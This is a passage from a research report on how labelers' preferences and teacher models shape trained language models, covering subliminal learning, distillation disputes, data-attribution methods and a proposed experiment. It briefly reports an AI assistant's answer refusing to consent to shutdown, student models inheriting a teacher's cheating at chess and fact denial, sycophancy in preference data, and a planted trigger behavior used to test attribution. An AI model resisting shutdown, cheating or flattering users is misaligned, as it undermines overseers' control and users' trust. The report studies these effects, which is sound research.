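| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. Models often do share one, because developers distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1.

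Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that the student learns this shift. Consistent with this, when adding such a direction to a model failed to induce a preference, such as one for raccoons, students did not pick up that preference either. The directions also explained a model's own outputs better than another model's, which would account for the weak transfer between models. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal is how often each number appears. When they replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo.

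*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) is only partly right to attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that restricts how a model's weights can change. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student whose weights could all change freely named cats 3% of the time, while one with the tightest LoRA restriction did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, even unrestricted training passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so 87% is close to a maximum.

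More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher that was trained to count letters and then answered unrelated everyday requests. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when the researchers limited training to one part of both models. A control student trained on the untrained model's answers stayed at 27%. In another experiment, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%. The hardest skill tested, imitating a small random neural network, passed only when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities.

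These experiments use teachers with one strong, artificial trait. A labeling team's slight fondness for a phrase is a much weaker signal, and none of the studies tested whether a signal that weak can pass to a student model through numbers. The phrase can spread more directly anyway, because a teacher that uses it will write it into the training text.

### Models that rate, and labelers who use chatbots

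A model that judges answers can influence a student model without writing anything for it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that judge models tend to favor longer answers and sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Shuffling the answers, as DeepSeek did for R1, corrects the bias from answer order but not the preference for longer answers.

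A model can also pass on its values by scoring another model's answers. Tang and Yen had students write their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, while one of their Qwen teachers only scored the answers by the probability it assigned to each token. Students scored by the reckless teacher avoided harm less often than those scored by the cautious one (28.4% versus 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 33.4% versus 42.5% for Granite). An ordinary judge may have less influence because it gives one verdict on a whole answer, which carries less information than a score for every token.

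A model can even pass on a preference by selecting among human ratings. Feng and colleagues tested a method that starts from an existing dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. For each pair, it calculates

w = (log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, when the model has been told to love owls) − (the same log-odds without that instruction).

The method keeps the pairs for which the instruction most increases the model's agreement with the original rating. When Feng and colleagues trained student models on these pairs with DPO, some of the students began to write about owls. So a developer that uses a model to pick the "best" human ratings may add that model's preferences to the data, even if people wrote and rated every answer.

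The result also complicates the earlier formula for preference training, in which a smaller β strengthens whatever raters prefer. In this experiment, a larger β strengthened the hidden preference, and students trained on one dataset barely acquired it when β was 0.02. Feng and colleagues suggest that a larger β favors simple solutions, such as loving owls, because it limits change more tightly.

Labelers can bring model-written text into the data. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of them had used a language model. In a second study that year, Veselovsky and other colleagues estimated the share at around 30%. They roughly halved it by asking workers not to use chatbots and by making copying harder. The chatbot-assisted summaries were good but unusually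 similar to each other.

These figures are old and come from crowd workers doing one kind of task, so they are a poor guide to what paid experts do in 2026. Vendors now check whether labelers use chatbots, but chatbots have also become much better and their output is harder to detect. If a labeler in Nairobi pastes in ChatGPT's answer, the developer receives text in ChatGPT's style that is attributed to a Kenyan author. This would make labelers in different countries look more alike than they are, so a study of their work could miss real differences.

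### Identifying a student's teacher

If student models resemble their teachers, their text might reveal which model taught them. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlap in words and phrases was unreliable, so shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of a common source than it looks. But students did mimic their teachers' grammatical templates, such as particular sequences of adjectives and nouns.

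*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the student's base model as a reference, so that habits the student had before distillation don't count as evidence. The study tests the method on models whose teacher is known, including the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It also notes that clean test cases are scarce because most leading models may already have learned from one another.

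Some models identify themselves as another company's model when users ask who they are. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude in English, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes calls itself DeepSeek in Chinese. People often take these answers as proof of copying.

The post's experiments show that a model can learn to identify as another model even from text that never names it. The researchers trained base models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing all names of models and companies. OLMo 3 32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of answers after training on human-written text and in 52.8% after training on text by Claude Sonnet 4.

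This is probably because base models have learned from the many chatbot conversations on the web that text in a certain style comes from a speaker called Claude. When the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of three models. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned from Claude's answers directly, or it may just write in a similar style.

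A model can also adopt another model's name without adopting its values. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model called itself Claude 40% of the time but kept its own positions on China, such as calling Taiwan an inalienable part of the country every time. The apparent conflict with Conmy's result may come from differences in training. Conmy trained a base model on 20,000 answers, while this Qwen model had already been post-trained and saw only 1,000. Replacing existing positions may be harder than instilling new ones.

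### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. In June, the company made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

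In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, including reasoning traces, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also said that DeepSeek had used such material to train V3 and R1.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common practice that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate and that leading labs routinely distill their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts and violations of terms of service.

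Anthropic can observe traffic from suspicious accounts but can't see what another company does with the answers. The volume of answers would be ample for training, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 SFT examples in total for R1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. The U.S. and Chinese governments also have a stake in how that question is answered.

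### How a labeler's taste can cross borders

Through distillation, a labeler can influence a model whose developer never hired them. Suppose a labeler in Manila rated answers for an American chatbot. If the US agencies are right, DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' outputs. R1 then generated some of the training data for Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute built in Seattle. A turn of phrase that the labeler liked could have passed from the American chatbot to R1 in China, then back to the United States in Olmo 3.

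Each step in this chain is plausible, but a slight preference would probably fade along the way. If every round of training preserved three-quarters of a difference, about 42% would remain after three rounds. Many teacher models contribute to one student model, which dilutes each teacher's influence, and later reinforcement learning can overwrite it. But a trait can also grow if a filter or judge happens to favor it.

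None of these studies traced real labelers' preferences through a teacher model to a student model. Liu and colleagues came closest, but their teacher models learned from majority survey responses rather than from labelers' work.

Shared teacher models make comparisons between labeling countries less reliable. Two models whose labelers live on different continents may resemble each other because they learned from the same teacher. If a teacher generates most of a model's examples, moving the developer's own labeling work from Kenya to Nepal may have little effect on the model.

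The teacher's origin may then matter more than the labelers' location. Filters like those Olmo 3's developers applied to its Chinese teachers' answers may not prevent a student from inheriting its teacher's behavior. Conmy's experiment used prompts from the same collection, and the student still learned to deny facts from answers that hardly mentioned China. Olmo 3's developers could test whether it inherited anything similar by giving the finished model and its base model the same 90 questions.

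## Tracing a behavior back to the people who labeled the data

Comparing a finished model with its base model shows that training changed a behavior, but not which examples changed it or who produced them. Researchers use data attribution to try to find out. They start by asking how the behavior would differ if a developer removed some of the training examples and trained the model again.

Researchers express the behavior as a number f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. The effect of removing a set of examples is the value of f for a model trained without them, minus its value for a model trained on everything. Researchers can measure this directly by retraining the model, but doing so for each example in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs. Most methods therefore estimate the effect from a model that has already been trained.

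### Estimating an example's effect without retraining

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how much a single observation affects a fitted model. For a training example z, the formula is

influence of z on f = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z).

The last term describes how the model's error on z would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. Where the curvature is high, even a small change would make the model worse on many other examples, so multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the movement in those directions. The first term converts the resulting movement into a change in the behavior. A positive result means the example promotes the behavior. Removing an example from a dataset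 of N examples should change f by about −influence/N.

A model with a single parameter illustrates the formula. Suppose it learns only what share of 1,000 ratings favor a certain phrase, and 530 do, so the parameter is 0.53. With the loss ½(parameter − x)², where x is 1 for a rating in favor and 0 for one against, H and the gradient of f both equal 1. The influence of a rating is then x − 0.53, or 0.47 for a rating in favor and −0.53 for one against. The formula predicts that removing one favorable rating lowers the share by 0.47/1,000, or 0.00047. The actual new share, 529/999, is lower by the same amount to five decimal places.

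The Hessian of a language model with a billion parameters has a billion times a billion entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to make the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It works in four steps.

1. Treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring how layers interact.
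2. Within a layer, approximate the curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals that enter the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output.
3. Find the main directions of this approximation, measure how much the gradients really vary along each, and correct the curvature accordingly.
4. Add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, so that taking the inverse doesn't produce enormous numbers.

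For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about three million. But the method still requires the gradient of every training example searched, and computing those for a whole pretraining collection would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only part of it, at least 10 million passages in most of their experiments.

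TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the model instead. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, which reduces the problem to logistic regression, where a good formula for estimating the effect of removing a data point has existed for decades. It then compresses each example's gradient with a random matrix that roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another. Finally, it averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero. It needs the averaging because two training runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently, and no training example accounts for that difference.

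### How accurate the estimates are

Park and colleagues test attribution methods with a measure called the linear datamodeling score. They train models on many random halves of the data and record each model's behavior. They then predict that behavior by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each half. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behavior, so a perfect method scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The test takes a lot of computing, since they trained five models on each of 100 random halves. On image classifiers and small language models, TRAK did about as well as a method that needs thousands of training runs, with less than a hundredth of the computing on average.

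Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC predicts what happens when a trained model adjusts to one more example while its parameters and outputs stay close to where they were, which is a weaker test than comparing it with retraining. EK-FAC did about as well as slower methods. They did not examine how closely it matches real training, and they expected it to miss large reorganizations inside a network. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.612 for EK-FAC on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters. The score falls to 0.523 when the calculation leaves out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues' did.

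According to a theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's linear approximation adds substantial error to its scores but still separates very influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can erase that separation. So a list of the most influential examples may be reliable even when the estimated sizes of their effects are not, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add up the effects of thousands of labels.

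A newer method, MAGIC, avoids most of this error by differentiating through the entire training run, from the final behavior back to the weight of each example. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) describe its predictions as near-perfect in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, but tracing each behavior requires another pass through the whole run. They developed versions that need less computation and tested them on a language model with 92 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of a large open model.

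According to *MAGIC* (2025), the method predicts how one specific model would have turned out with different data and the same random choices, whereas older methods predict how a newly trained model would behave. The first kind of prediction is the one needed to determine whether Kenyan labelers gave a particular chatbot its habits, while determining whether hiring in Kenya tends to produce such habits requires the second kind, averaged over many training runs.

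### Why text matching is not enough

A simpler approach searches the training data for text from the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this across trillions of tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, then ranks the documents that contain them by relevance. It is fast, but sensitive to small edits. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but above 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source.

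Even an exact match between a model's wording and a labeler's is weak evidence that the labeler's text caused the behavior. If a phrase occurs in 10,000 documents, removing the one that a labeler wrote would probably not change what the model does. Text matching also can't detect the influence of people who only rate answers. It is most useful for rare wording in example answers, where a match can at least show that a labeler wrote the phrase before the model used it.

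### Reasoning draws on many documents

The first large attribution studies covered pretraining, which involves no labelers, but they show that the sources of a behavior can be widely scattered. Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passages included a scene in which the fictional computer Hal talks with the crew who are about to leave it, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

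No single passage had much influence in the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. No passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. The researchers concluded that typical behaviors come from many examples together. The method can also miss relevant passages, since a passage's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

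In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to simple mathematical reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger.

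The influential documents for reasoning more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about finding the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included one that explained the procedure in code or mathematics. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, whereas the model relied on different documents for each factual question. Ruis and colleagues also checked the method by retraining a 7-billion-parameter model without the fine-tuning examples that EK-FAC ranked as most influential. That model lost significantly more accuracy than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

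If reasoning habits spread the same way, looking for the one labeler who taught a model to check its work is probably futile. But the study can't show how much labelers contributed, because its rankings exclude the fine-tuning data. It also covered only a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining text, so it could have missed rare documents with a large effect. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

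*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) studies fine-tuning and finds that the exploratory parts of long reasoning traces, where the writer tries alternatives, consistently improve performance. Some researchers had regarded these parts as overthinking. Training on difficult mathematics problems also improved coding, and training on easy coding problems improved mathematics. Whoever writes the traces, whether a person or a teacher model, can therefore affect how well a model reasons. The study didn't compare different writers, so it doesn't show whether their backgrounds matter.

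### Finding biased ratings

Only a few studies have applied attribution to labelers' judgments. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made two biased versions of a dataset of 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one version to favor the longer answer, and 4.17% in the other to favor the more sycophantic one. They then trained a reward model on each version and tried to find the reversed labels.

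To find labels that contributed to a particular bias, they used a small set of comparisons without that bias. For length bias, these were cases in which people had preferred a short, helpful answer. They treated a label as suspect if it made the reward model less accurate on this set. Given one altered and one unaltered label chosen at random, the method scored the altered one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other statistical detectors reached about 60%.

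The method also worked on the original labels. Min and colleagues had people check the 100 labels that looked most biased toward length, and 47 were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random. But the method depends on a good comparison set, and the 80% figure fell to 62% when they took that set from a different data collection. A researcher looking for the preferences of a country's labelers would need examples from the same project that don't reflect those preferences, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

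Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing two labelers. It simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. They used influence scores to find which of the non-expert's 8,218 ratings most helped or hurt a reward model's agreement with the expert on 432 other comparisons. Using those results to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement between the two labelers by 15.8%. So attribution can detect a difference in priorities, at least when both labelers follow simple formulas and agree on how to score each quality. Real labelers from two countries might also disagree about what counts as coherent.

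### When no small set of examples is responsible

Recent work on post-training suggests that many behaviors come from large numbers of examples rather than a few bad ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to remove sycophancy from a model by deleting the preference data that seemed to cause it. To find that data, it used an attribution method that measures how DPO changes the model's internal activity and looks for examples that push in the same direction. The method's inventors had reduced a different fault by 63% by deleting 30,000 examples. For sycophancy, deleting 60,000 examples had no effect, which suggests that the cause is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

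*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in three preference datasets, the preferred answers were on average somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, but ties were common and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure toward agreement also depended on the subject and on how the ratings were collected. Ratings from two countries could therefore differ because the vendors used different interfaces.

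In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to choose which training examples to change, then measured the effect on abstention, a model's willingness to admit that a question has no reliable answer. They tested four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they changed the most influential 2.5% of the SFT examples and retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but rewriting the answers changed abstention in the intended direction, much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

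Changing labelers is more like rewriting training examples than deleting them. If a vendor moves a project from Kenya to Nepal, the prompts stay the same but different people answer them. So if deleting one group's examples had little effect on a model, that would not show that the group had little influence. However, Luo and colleagues replaced ordinary answers with admissions of ignorance, which is a much larger change than the difference between two competent writers' answers would be.

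### Reinforcement learning makes its own data

The influence formula assumes a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so removing one early example changes the answers it writes later. A labeler's seed example may have its main effect through thousands of attempts that the labeler never saw. These attempts are often unavailable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores training data for sycophancy stage by stage but has to skip reinforcement learning, because developers release only the prompts and rewards.

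In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution works at this stage by planting a behavior with a known cause. He first used ten examples to teach a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, he gave extra reward to some of the attempts that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the attempts that received extra reward and retraining had reduced the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

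Standard methods were then tested on identifying the boosted attempts. The table shows what share of their picks were correct in three training runs that differed only in random choices.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Comparison with the second row, which ignores the behavior, shows that the attribution methods are less successful than they look. Under GRPO, the training algorithm used here, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. The extra rewards gave answers in the same group different totals, so those steps had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but had not identified the attempts that taught it to write "QZXBT".

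When Nautiyal scored individual attempts and adjusted for the probability the model assigned to its own text, the results varied from run to run. In one run, the method ranked attempts with the behavior above others 62% of the time, but only 53% of the time on a fresh sample from the same model. The clearest positive result was for single tokens, where the gradient of "QZXBT" pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, but this signal disappeared among the many other tokens in a whole answer.

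*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) offers a more optimistic view of reinforcement learning. It uses attribution during PPO to filter out attempts that seem to reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Attribution scores can be useful for this filtering without being accurate enough to identify a cause. To trace a behavior to labelers, it is safer to apply attribution to the model before reinforcement learning, then check by retraining whether the effect survives.

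### Adding up the influence of a country's labels

If a behavior comes from slight preferences in thousands of labels, a list of the 100 most influential examples is of little use, but comparing the total influence of labels from each country might show a difference. These totals are easy to compute because the estimated effect of a group of labels is the sum of their individual influence scores.

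The closest precedent is a study of individual crowdworkers. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) added up the influence of the examples each crowdworker had written for a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed workers' examples and retrained the model. The predicted and actual effects on test performance had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. Workers who wrote more examples did not have more influence, and those who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. A country's labelers might likewise affect how a model writes business letters without affecting how it writes poetry.

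Koh and colleagues also found that summed influence scores usually underestimate the effect of removing a large group. The earlier model of 1,000 ratings shows why. Suppose 300 ratings come from country A, where 60% favor the phrase, and 700 from country B, where 50% do. The influence scores for A's ratings add up to 180 × 0.47 − 120 × 0.53 = 21, so the formula predicts that removing them lowers the share by 21/1,000, or 2.1 points. The share actually falls 3 points, from 53% to 50%, because each remaining rating counts for more once A's are gone.

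Redundancy adds to the problem in a language model. If 500 labelers reward the same phrase, removing one changes almost nothing, since the other 499 still teach it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that a coherent group's influence is often greater than the sum of its members' individual influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples. Koh and colleagues tested only simple models whose loss has a single minimum, and even for those they constructed cases where the sum had the wrong sign. A country's total can therefore justify an investigation, but it doesn't measure the combined influence of that country's labelers.

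### Comparing the total with shuffled country tags

Any two groups of labelers will have different totals, so a researcher needs to know how much of a difference chance alone would produce. One way to estimate this is to shuffle the country tags many times and recalculate the totals each time. Suppose six labelers have each rated 200 answers. The table shows, with invented numbers, how much each person's ratings raise the share of the model's answers that contain a certain phrase.

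| Labeler | Country | Total influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenya | +0.5 |
| 2 | Kenya | +0.3 |
| 3 | Kenya | +0.1 |
| 4 | Philippines | +0.2 |
| 5 | Philippines | −0.1 |
| 6 | Philippines | −0.4 |

The Kenyan total is +0.9 and the Philippine total is −0.3. Of the 20 ways to tag three of these six people "Kenya", two produce a total of at least 0.9: the real one, and the one in which labeler 4 replaces labeler 3. A Kenyan total this high would arise by chance one time in ten, which is weak evidence. With only six labelers, even the most extreme arrangement has a probability of one in 20. With 20 people from each country, there are about 138 billion arrangements, and a random sample of a few thousand is enough to estimate the probability.

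The researcher has to shuffle by labeler, keeping each person's ratings together, because Labeler 1 may happen to love the phrase. Shuffling the 1,200 ratings separately would scatter that person's taste across both groups and make the observed difference look far more unusual than it is.

The shuffled comparison is fair only if the two groups did the same work. Suppose the vendor sent the medical questions to Kenya and the requests for poems to the Philippines. The totals would then differ because of the subjects, even if the labelers had the same tastes. Different guidelines would also skew the totals. The researcher should swap tags only between people who rated the same prompts in the same language, with the same instructions and interface. If each kind of task went to only one country, no swap is possible, and no calculation on the existing data can separate the effect of the country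 from the effect of the task.

A cohort that writes longer or more unusual answers may have larger gradients, and so a larger total influence, even if it doesn't promote the behavior. Nautiyal's result suggests checking for this by repeating the test with gradient size in place of influence.

If people in both countries rated the same pair of answers, the researcher can estimate the effect of replacing labelers instead of removing them. The calculation subtracts the influence of the old label from that of the new one. In the model of 1,000 ratings, replacing A's 300 ratings with 300 at B's rate of 50% gives an estimate of −3 points, which is exactly right because the amount of data stays the same. Replacement is also closer than removal to the definition of an imprint.

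All of this depends on records that developers have not published and may not have. For every label, the analysis needs an anonymous code for the labeler, the labeler's country and first language, the prompt and the answers shown, the version of the guidelines, the date and the vendor. For written answers, it also needs the draft before reviewers edited it and any sign that the labeler used a chatbot. The developer also has to report which labels survived filtering and at which stage they entered training. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly argues that each step in building reasoning data hides a different confounding factor and so needs its own records. For the trace-writing step, the factor to track is the reasoning style that the model inherits.

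A developer with such records may not need influence functions. Retraining once per example is impractical, but retraining once per country takes only a handful of runs, and post-training takes far less compute than pretraining. The developer could leave out one country's labels and compare the result with a run that leaves out an equal number of randomly chosen labels from the same prompts. If the runs differed, influence scores would then be most useful for finding which labels to read.

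### An experiment that could confirm an imprint

Outside researchers lack these records, but they can run an experiment instead of relying on events like the vendor's withdrawal, which Chooi used. The design for preference training would be as follows.

1. Take one base model, and prepare one set of prompts with a fixed pair of answers to each. The two answers must differ in the behavior of interest.
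2. Recruit labelers in at least two countries. Give them the same guidelines, language and interface during the same weeks, and distribute the pairs at random.
3. Divide each country's labelers at random into two or more teams, and train separate copies of the model on each team's ratings, with the same settings and several random seeds.
4. Test every copy, and the base model, on the same new prompts, using a measure chosen in advance.
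5. Compare the gap between countries with the gaps between teams from the same country and between seeds.

If the labelers' country influenced the model's behavior, the gap between countries would be clearly larger than the other two gaps. The same design works for example answers that the labelers write themselves, but researchers then need to account for differences in length. They should also record the labelers' age, education and politics, and either match the groups on these traits or adjust for them.

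The number of ratings is the main obstacle. Juzek and Ward's participants preferred the version with more chatbot vocabulary 52.4% of the time. Suppose labelers in another country have no preference and choose it 50% of the time, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The usual formula for comparing two shares near 50% gives the number of independent ratings needed in each country:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.024² ≈ 6,800.

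The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many ratings. Juzek and Ward had 4,039 usable ratings, so even a second group of the same size from another country would probably have been too small.

Ratings are independent only if each person gives just one, which is wasteful. When each person gives several, their ratings partly reflect the same taste, so the experiment needs more ratings. The table assumes that labelers vary as much as in the earlier example of team sizes, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

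| Ratings per labeler | Labelers needed per country | Ratings needed per country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| 20 | 1,380 | 27,500 |
| 100 | 1,150 | 115,000 |

The experiment needs at least about 1,090 labelers per country, however many ratings each person gives. If labelers varied only half as much, the minimum would be about 270. A pilot study should therefore measure this variation before anyone sets the size of the experiment. The public dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries could provide a first estimate.

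These figures cover only the difference between the ratings. Training adds noise that more ratings can't remove. If models trained on identical data with different seeds vary by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), detecting a 2.4-point gap between countries takes about 11 training runs per country. If they vary by 1 point, about three are enough. Nautiyal's three runs with identical settings produced the planted behavior in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. With that much variation, one model per country would be worthless as evidence. Preference training may also enlarge the gap, as the idealized formula predicts, and fewer runs would then be enough.

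Small models would keep the training affordable. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences models in consistent ways across model sizes, although the large language models it tested had only 760 million parameters. A pilot with a small model could at least show which behaviors are worth testing on a larger one.

The experiment needs one more stage to apply to reasoning models. The researchers would train every copy with the same RLVR on the same problems, testing each copy before and after. They should compare the final answers and the reasoning traces separately, because a difference in wording could persist in both or only in the answers. Reinforcement learning might also enlarge a difference that was too small to detect beforehand, so the researchers should run this stage even if they find no difference in the first test.
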